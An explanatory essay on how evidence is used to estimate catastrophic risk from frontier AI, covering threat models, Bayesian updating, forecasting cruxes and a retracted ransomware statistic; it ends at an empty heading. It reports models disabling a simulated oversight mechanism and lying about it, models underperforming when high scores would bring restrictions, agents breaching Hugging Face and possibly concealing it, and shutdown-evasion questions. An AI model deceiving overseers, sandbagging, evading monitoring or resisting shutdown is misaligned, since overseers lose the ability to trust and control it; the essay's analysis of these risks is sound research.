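# How evidence from frontier AI development is used to assess catastrophic risk

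## The risks in question and the kinds of evidence about them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that companies build on them, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is the chance that these systems cause harm on a global scale. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers have tried to estimate this chance and disagree widely. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate an accident rate as they can for aircraft or surgery. Estimates rest instead on indirect evidence: how models perform in tests, what has gone wrong so far, how companies and governments behave, and what experts expect.

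### What counts as a catastrophe

People in this field use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes, so an estimate means little unless its author specifies the event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts), defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, which is over 800 million people at the current population. Others estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

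Some laws set far lower thresholds for harm. A paper on AI-enabled terrorism that the computer scientist Stephen Casper co-wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said he and his co-authors chose those numbers because certain frontier AI laws use some of the same thresholds to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk".

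Killing 10% of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the legal threshold of fifty, and a bad enough ransomware attack could pass the law's billion-dollar threshold without killing anyone. One person can therefore give very different probabilities for different definitions of catastrophe without contradicting herself. For example, she might give a 40% chance by 2035 to an AI-enabled event above the legal threshold, 2% to AI killing over 10% of humanity within five years, and 0.5% to an existential catastrophe (these figures are invented). She would seem panicked if only the 40% were quoted, and calm if only the 0.5% were. Anyone who compared her 40% with a colleague's 2% for the 10% threshold would report a twentyfold disagreement, even though the two gave the same estimate for that threshold.

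A reader also cannot reliably convert an estimate for one definition into an estimate for another. Every event that kills over 10% of humanity also passes the legal threshold, so the estimate for the legal threshold must be higher, but the definitions don't determine by how much. An existential catastrophe might not meet the 10% threshold, because a permanent collapse could unfold over decades without killing a tenth of humanity in any five-year window.

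Some definitions have no numerical threshold. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report dated November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) treat "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" as a single category of risks whose consequences are widespread, hard to reverse, and might threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. They include loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Because the category depends on the mechanism as well as the scale, they can write that actual harms within it "are emerging" even though nothing close to 800 million deaths has occurred. Readers would be badly misled if they applied that phrase to the 10% threshold.

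### Two threat models

A threat model is a stated causal path from an AI system to a harm. Two of them dominate the assessment of frontier AI.

In the misuse model, people who want to do harm use AI to mount a biological or cyber attack that they could not mount without it, or could mount only on a smaller scale. An AI model that troubleshoots laboratory work could give more people the expertise to start an epidemic. For a cyber attack, a model could supply labour as well as skill, since it can search for software flaws and write code to exploit them around the clock. Casper thinks the models of mid-2026 may already be close to what large attacks on infrastructure or companies would need. A pathogen spreads by itself, so a biological attack could reach the 10% threshold fairly directly. A cyber attack can easily pass the legal threshold, but to kill hundreds of millions of people it would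 have to cause something further, such as a long failure of power or food supply across many countries at once.

In the loss-of-control model, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it, so harm can occur without anyone wanting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group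 of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, uses a wider definition that requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An episode that engineers end within days might meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one, so whether loss of control has already happened can depend on the definition used.

### From capability to harm

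In both threat models, several things must go wrong together. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity (what a system tends to do without being asked), and a deployment environment where the system has access and permissions. They discuss oversight separately, but if we count its failure as a fourth condition, the same list also describes misuse, with a human's intent in place of the model's propensity.

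| Link | Biological or cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gives help that the attackers lacked | The system can plan over long periods and hide what it does |
| Intent or propensity | Someone wants to cause mass harm | The system tends to pursue goals that nobody gave it |
| Opportunity | The attackers can get materials, equipment or network access | The system has access and permissions in places that matter |
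| Failed safeguards | Refusals, filters, account bans and outside defences do not stop them | Monitoring and shutdown do not work |

Most findings concern the capability row of this table. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is evidence about capability, but not about how many people want to start an epidemic or whether they could obtain equipment and regulated materials, which some experts still consider serious obstacles for a novice. It is also incomplete evidence of capability, because answering questions about laboratory work differs from doing it. Researchers try to address this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI help and with the tools they already had. Early studies found little or no effect, but a later one found that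 models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially on tasks used as stand-ins for acquiring a bioweapon.

Casper's observations about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, belong in the safeguards row. He said that retraining such a model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 that users have already "uncensored". Many of those models may be too weak to help with anything catastrophic. His point matters more when combined with another, that open models trail the best closed ones by only about six months.

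It is easy to mistake evidence of capability for evidence of propensity. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The instruction supplied much of the motive, so the result is better evidence that the models were able to do these things than that they would do them unprompted.

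In a hypothetical case, an assessor gives capability a 50% chance, intent 20%, opportunity 20% and failed safeguards 10%, each assuming that the earlier conditions are met. The overall probability is the product, 0.2%. If a test then proves that the capability exists, the total rises to 0.4%, and no capability result can raise it further unless the assessor also changes one of the other three figures. The assessor may have reason to do so, because a model that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at breaking the monitoring around it. Raising the figure for failed safeguards from 10% to 30% for this reason would bring the total to 1.2%. Much of the disagreement over dramatic test results is about whether, and by how much, they should change these other estimates.

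Occasionally one event bears on every link. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel gave two interpretations of the breach. The default one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case the lesson is about safeguards. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, in which case the lesson is about propensity. Which interpretation is right matters a good deal for any long-run estimate, because a company can fix an insecure test environment in weeks, but a tendency that comes from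 training could return with each new model. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat its uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable. That seems right, since people stopped this breach but may find the next system harder to stop.

### Kinds of evidence

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide the evidence into three kinds. Model evaluations reveal potentially dangerous capabilities, and incident records document actual harm. For long-term and high-impact risks, they use the judgement of experts and institutions.

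Evaluations let a developer test for a dangerous ability before anybody has used it. But a score may not reflect what the model can do outside the test. It can overstate ability if the model saw the questions in training or found a shortcut, and understate it if the testers did not draw out everything the model could do. A newer problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

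An incident is stronger evidence in one respect, because if harm occurred, every step needed to cause it also occurred, at least at that scale. But incident records include only harms that have already happened, so they exclude the catastrophe in question, and counts based on press reports rise with press attention as well as with harm.

Expert judgement is the only kind of evidence that directly addresses the probability of catastrophe, but it is also the least independent, because experts base their views on the same evaluations and incident reports as everyone else. If an assessor changes her estimate because of a test result, then changes it again because experts have become more worried about that result, she has partly counted it twice.

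A fourth kind of evidence is the conduct of companies and governments. Companies know things about their models that they do not publish, and a costly decision can reveal some of it. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each applied extra safeguards to a new model because of biological or chemical risk. Anthropic said it had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 crossed the relevant capability threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. Its decision is therefore evidence of the company's uncertainty, but only weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

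The more people give up to make a decision, the more it reveals about how serious they think a risk is. The Harvard Gazette mentions that OpenAI recently announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns, and that Anthropic recently warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Pausing training means losing time to competitors. A company sacrifices little by putting a warning in a prospectus, and the warning may protect it from later shareholder lawsuits, so it might well include one even if it thought the risk remote. Government action is even harder to interpret, because laws also reflect lobbying, elections and foreign policy. A 50-casualty threshold in a statute indicates what legislators thought worth regulating, but it is very little evidence of how probable they thought it was.

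Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found the combined evidence strong for fraud and cyberattacks, where incidents are numerous and increasing. For catastrophic and existential risks, they found limited real-world exposure, and the evidence came mainly from capability evaluations and experts. They concluded that the conditions that would trigger these risks, and their likelihood, remain uncertain. Their ratings are qualitative comparisons of public material, without numerical cut-offs.

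There is good evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used AI to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. But Bengio and colleagues were unsure whether AI has made cyberattacks worse overall, because better detection could also explain part of the recorded increase. The agreement between the large reviews is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from overlapping groups of people reading much of the same literature. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh was an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*, and his own report with Zeng cites it for several claims about cyberattacks.

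### The rule for updating an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from a piece of evidence to a new estimate, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

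where "prior" means before the observation and "posterior" means after it. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will kill over 10% of humanity by some date at 1%, and then sees something that had a 50% chance of happening if that hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 5. The odds go from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, and 5 divided by 104 is about 4.8%. The estimate has almost quintupled and is still under one in twenty.

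Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and accepted the same likelihood ratio would end at odds of 5 to 4, or about 56%. The two people agree on how strong the evidence is, but the ratio between their odds is the same as before. Two published estimates can therefore differ even if neither author has misread the recent evidence.

The ratio depends on both probabilities, but people tend to forget the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false. For example, a developer might announce that its tests could not rule out that its models help novices make bioweapons. If developers would make such announcements 90% of the time when their models do give dangerous help, and 60% of the time when they do not (because the tests are imprecise and the company is cautious), the ratio is only 1.5. The announcement would then raise a 1% prior probability that the models give dangerous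 help to about 1.5%.

The rule also applies to years without a catastrophe. Sceptics can fairly point out that AI has caused no global catastrophe so far, but how much this should lower someone's estimate of the risk depends on when they expected the danger. For someone who always thought the danger lay in systems of the 2030s, a 2026 without catastrophe was nearly certain whether or not the risk was real, so the likelihood ratio is just under 1 and the estimate should barely fall. Someone who had expected disaster by 2025 should lower their estimate a lot.

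### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to respond to AI risks while the evidence is still incomplete, a difficulty Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm from AI.

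Evidence about these risks accumulates slowly for practical reasons. A realistic study of whether AI helps people make biological weapons could break national security law or the treaties against such weapons, so researchers test harmless procedures instead. Data on how states use AI is often classified, and developers keep much of what they know about their models private. By the time researchers publish a careful study, the model they tested may be well behind the best one available.

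Rules made early can become outdated. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which was a sensible proxy for capability when officials chose it. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine such thresholds. Their own review illustrates the risk of waiting for more evidence. Published in February 2026 and covering evidence published before December 2025, it stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world. By September the UN panel was analysing the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents. The review's judgement about loss of control may still hold under its strict definition, but a minister who relied on its description of cyber risk would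 have been out of date within months.

The International AI Safety Report team published an interim update in October 2025 because, as its members wrote in an opinion piece for Transformer, the field was moving too fast for one annual report. At the report's launch the following February, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The UN panel restated the dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel's members added that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent risk assessment are still "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

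Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a government would need if it waited for near-proof before acting. Raising the estimated probability that a danger is real from 1% to 95% means raising the odds from 1:99 to 19:1, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 1,881. It is hard to name observations, short of the catastrophe itself, that would supply it. A government that chose to act at 5% would need a ratio of only about 5.2, but if its estimates were accurate, the danger would not be real in about 19 of 20 such cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the measure is and how easily the government can reverse it. Some measures also improve later estimates. China, the European Union and the United States have called for safety evaluations, incident reporting and similar disclosures, and have begun to introduce them, partly to produce evidence sooner.

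## Deciding in advance which developments would change the estimate

An assessor who chooses the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio after hearing the news can easily choose ones that support the view she already held, whatever the news was. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model deceives its overseers. If the model does, a worried assessor concludes that the danger is now plain. If it does not, she concludes that it must have hidden its intentions, and worries more. A sceptic can dismiss deception as an artefact of a contrived test and take its absence as reassurance.

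To avoid this, an assessor can write down beforehand what she would count as evidence. The entry should name a risk with a threshold and a date, an event that will clearly have happened or not by some earlier date, and whoever will judge whether it has. It should also give the probability that the event happens, and her estimates of the risk if it does and if it does not. These two estimates are conditional forecasts, because each assumes an outcome of the event. If they are far apart and the event could plausibly go either way, she has found a crux, a question that will be answered soon and whose answer would change her estimate of a later risk.

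### An experiment with sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a format in which people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would move each side. It asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look together for the cruxes of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes the format as a promising way to break deadlocked debates.

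The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

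The risk in dispute was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either the population below one million or annual world output below a trillion dollars for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap between them from a factor of 250 to a factor of about 170.

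Even this overstates how far the two camps persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how politicians and the public reacted in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding between the camps doesn't explain the result well either, because in a closing survey each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other camp had written for itself.

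The camps were closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among sceptics. Sceptics mostly expected the danger later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

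The choice of outcome may also have hidden some agreement or disagreement. In a comment on the summary *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that his probability of extinction was perhaps a fifth of his probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI. But a wider definition did not close the gap by itself, since the medians were still 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

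### What an answer is worth

The organisers needed a way to rank candidate cruxes, because a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor thing to wait for. They used value of information, which measures how far someone should expect the answer to a question to shift her estimate. It takes the size of the shift for each possible answer and weights it by the probability of that answer. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux:

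VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where P(U|C) means the probability of U if C happens, and D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the size of a shift from q to p. The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than they would if the measure used percentage points. To compare people with very different starting estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues divided each result by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

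By this measure, the best single question for the median concerned participant was worth about 5% as much as certainty, and the best for the median sceptic about 10%. The study gives two example questions with roughly those values, and the likelihood ratios in the table follow from its figures.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
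| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 0.20 | 3.45 |
| Likelihood ratio if it does not | 1.27 | 0.41 |

We can derive the concerned participant's ratio by imagining 1,000 possible futures. Catastrophe occurs in 250 of them and the crux in 200. Of those 200, 6.2%, or 12.4 futures, end in catastrophe. The crux therefore occurs in 12.4 of the 250 catastrophic futures (5%) and in 187.6 of the other 750 (25%). Dividing 5% by 25% gives a ratio of 0.20, which means the crux is five times as probable in a world that avoids catastrophe. This crux is good news, such as a breakthrough in making AI systems safe. For the sceptic, catastrophe occurs in 10 of the 1,000 futures and the crux again in 200, of which 3.37%, or 6.74 futures, end in catastrophe. The crux therefore occurs in 67.4% of catastrophic futures and 19.5%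 of the rest, which gives a ratio of 3.45.

The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, always average back to the present one:

- Concerned: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%
- Sceptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

This is called conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for any coherent set of probabilities. If an event would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it. The worried assessor with the deception test broke this rule. Suppose her estimate starts at 10%, she gives the test a 5% chance of finding deception, and she would raise her estimate to 30% if it did. A clean result must then lower her estimate to about 8.9%. She can say that a clean result is weak evidence, because models may hide what they do, but she cannot treat it as a reason to worry more.

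The rule also applies to people who expect their own estimates to rise. One sceptic in the study said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The participant then realised that the present forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten. Similarly, someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher.

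### Which questions moved each camp

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that would take about ten minutes each to forecast and four that would take about an hour each. This table gives the value of some of these questions to the median member of each camp, as a share of the value of certainty.

| Question, with an answer due by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
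|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year or more | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 at least 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
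| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| US law requires testing of AI systems before release | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Concerned participants cared most about progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Sceptics wanted to know whether the means to kill everyone would exist and whether AI systems would seek power in practice. For instance, a system might swing an election on its own initiative, or behave in a way that led developers to shut down an expensive system.

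Each camp's best question was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. A superforecaster may reasonably think that other superforecasters would become alarmed only if they had seen something alarming, so this is less circular than it seems. But each camp gave little weight to the other's experts. The question about alignment researchers would on average widen the disagreement between the median pair of opponents, because only the worried person would react to the answer.

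Six questions had no value to the median member of either camp. Two were the questions on growth and mandatory testing. The other four were whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps, whether American views on AI would split along party lines, whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources), and whether scientists in other fields would accept that theory. Some failed because of their wording. Participants cared about power-seeking AI, but one expected the published demonstrations to be easy to produce and another couldn't tell what would qualify. Many saw no clear link between growth and the risk, and they didn't consider 4% extraordinary.

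A much larger jump in growth did matter to the concerned group, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. Six of the 11 thought that world output rising 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070 would lower the risk, and five thought it would raise it. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI is close. An assessor who writes only "watch economic growth" therefore hasn't committed to moving her estimate in either direction.

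These conditional forecasts are also unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a forecast, their median was a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. Each camp had only 11 people, so much of the ranking below the top few questions could be due to chance.

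### The crux that both camps shared

To find questions whose answers would reduce disagreement between opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, value of discrimination. It compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. The highest-scoring question was whether an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement between the median pair.

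The pair were a sceptic, given the alias Blake, whose estimate was 0.20%, and a concerned participant, given the alias Yael, whose estimate was 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. If they did not, the estimates would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22.17%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than the original gap. The published reduction is 1.2 points because the organisers calculated the 5.35% on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the original gap.

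Even that one point depends on whose probability we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because conservation of expected evidence means she cannot expect her own estimate to fall. With Blake's 15%, it is about 20.9. The crux narrows the expected gap only if Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding. The two sides would most likely move closer because 2030 arrives without the finding and the concerned group lowers its estimate slightly.

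The finding would be strong evidence for the median sceptic. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate would be 1%, ten times their starting figure, but their median probability of it happening was also 1%. Most of the concerned participants who expected a large change would become more worried. Two would become much less worried. One of these two would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a misaligned system clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them in a test.

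### What would settle it

The full wording requires credible evidence by 31 December 2030 that METR or a project with similar goals has established three abilities in the most advanced models. The models must be able to make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help, independently obtain the resources they need to run and replicate, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. They must demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, effectively enough to meet the evaluator's own standard. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts decides what most of them believe.

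Two of the concerned participants who thought a "yes" unlikely saw the shutdown condition as the main obstacle. One pointed out that copies running on rented cloud computers leave logs that investigators can follow, so the AI would have to find other hardware, perhaps by hacking. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong made the related point that, for models designed for specialised hardware, meeting one of the conditions would involve work that humans would need a team of engineers to do. Other participants worried that the answer could be "yes" because models only just passed, or because a safety organisation had an incentive to announce that they had.

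The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 does not meet this wording. It is relevant to whether agents can acquire resources, but it does not show that they could copy themselves and keep running against determined efforts to stop them, and people did stop them. The *International AI Safety Report* had judged earlier that year that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Neither is an evaluator's finding that models have all three abilities, so as of October 2026 an assessor should treat the question as open. It cannot resolve as "no" for another four years. Someone who had written only "AI agents do something dangerous on their own" could already have claimed a "yes", but would have learned less from it.

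### Combining several cruxes

When several cruxes come true at once, an assessor should not simply multiply their likelihood ratios. If she starts at 1% and two developments would each triple the odds on its own, multiplying gives a ninefold increase in the odds and an estimate of 8.3%. But if one development almost always brings the other with it, the pair provides little more evidence than one of them, and the estimate should be near 2.9%. Participants in the adversarial collaboration gave no forecasts for combinations, so nobody knows how far several developments together would have changed their estimates.

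In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method better suited to this problem. They asked experts to build trees of forecasting questions, which are simplified Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others). An assessor using a tree settles on an answer to one question before judging what the next would add, so she can see where two developments overlap. According to *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus opened that question to the public, along with the four indicators that proved most informative in the study, and also asks for forecasts of the final question conditional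 on each indicator.

An assessor shouldn't apply one study's probabilities to the other, because 5,000 survivors is a far stricter threshold than the collaboration's one million. The questions are easier to reuse. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of someone else's model and putting in one's own probabilities. This can show whether two people disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean.

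### Whether any event could serve as an alarm for everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no single event would persuade everyone at once. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Among people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is already evidence of fire, so Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving.

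He expected no such signal before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The evidence would remain ambiguous, and respectable people would go on disputing it. Experts can misjudge even their own field shortly before a breakthrough. One of his examples was Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. Anyone who waited for an agreed signal before preparing would therefore start too late.

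In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), the AI researcher Katja Grace replied that people have often acted on risks without an alarm, as evidence built up and more of them spoke openly about it. A narrower reply is that an assessor who wants to keep her own estimate honest needs a written commitment that she accepts herself, rather than an alarm that everyone accepts. The study shows that people can write such commitments.

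The collaboration mostly supports Yudkowsky on whether a shared alarm is possible. Resolving its best shared crux would leave about 95% of the median pair's disagreement in place. Even the two escalating disasters, which under the question's wording could mean AI killing 10,000 people and then 100,000, would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3%, though that is a thirteenfold increase. But people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

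## Tracing a claim to its source

An assessor who has written down what would change her estimate still has to find out whether it has happened. She will usually hear about it from a headline or a social media post, several steps away from anyone who observed something. Before updating, she can trace the claim back:

1. State the claim exactly, including the number, what it counts and the period it covers. Nobody can check "AI is behind most ransomware", but "attackers used AI in 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024" is either right or wrong.
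2. Find who made it first.
3. Open that document and read the passage that supports the claim, not just the title and summary.
4. Note what the author measured and what the author inferred from the measurement.
5. Find who has checked it and which part they checked, and look for later corrections.
6. Note who gains if people believe it, and who gains if they don't.

### The ransomware statistic

The 80.83% comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues. They examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. They named eight such groups, whose attack counts, from LockBit's 815 down to Funksec's 74, add up to 2,272. So they counted every attack by a group they had labelled AI-enabled, whether or not AI played any part in that attack. A group could have had all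 its attacks counted even if it had only once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note.

The wording then became stronger. *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, Briefly's copy of a report by The Register, quotes the headline of the blog post that MIT's business school wrote about the paper. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) reported the figure for the security trade press and assured readers that it "isn't theoretical".

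| Where | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the paper | attacks "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" | The attackers use AI for something |
| Summary of the same paper | "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" | AI does most of the work |
| MIT Sloan blog headline | 80% of attacks "now use artificial intelligence" | Each of these attacks involved AI |
| Sivesind | attacks "powered by artificial intelligence" | AI does most of the work |

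The biggest change was between the paper's body and its summary, so a reader who opened the original but read only the summary would have missed it. Company documents can have the same problem. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examined the GPT-4o system card, where OpenAI reported the model's test results. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "Medium", although its voice mode rated low and its text mode only "marginally" crossed into medium.

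Step 3 also includes checking the sources an author cites. For four of the eight ransomware groups, the paper's table cites an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of these advisories mention AI. Those four groups carried out 1,707 of the eight groups' 2,272 attacks. Without them the share falls from 81% to 20%, and even that 20% would count every attack by the remaining groups, whether or not the attack used AI.

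In October 2025, professionals who track these groups criticized the paper. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes one of them, Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that records from companies that respond to break-ins show attackers getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that it also gave its blog post a more neutral title.

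Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor that stood to gain if companies feared AI-driven attacks. That was a good reason to examine the method closely, though anyone who added up the eight counts could have found the flaw without knowing this. An assessor who raised her estimate because of the withdrawn number should return to her earlier estimate, but the withdrawal doesn't show that criminals rarely use AI.

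### The Erdős problems

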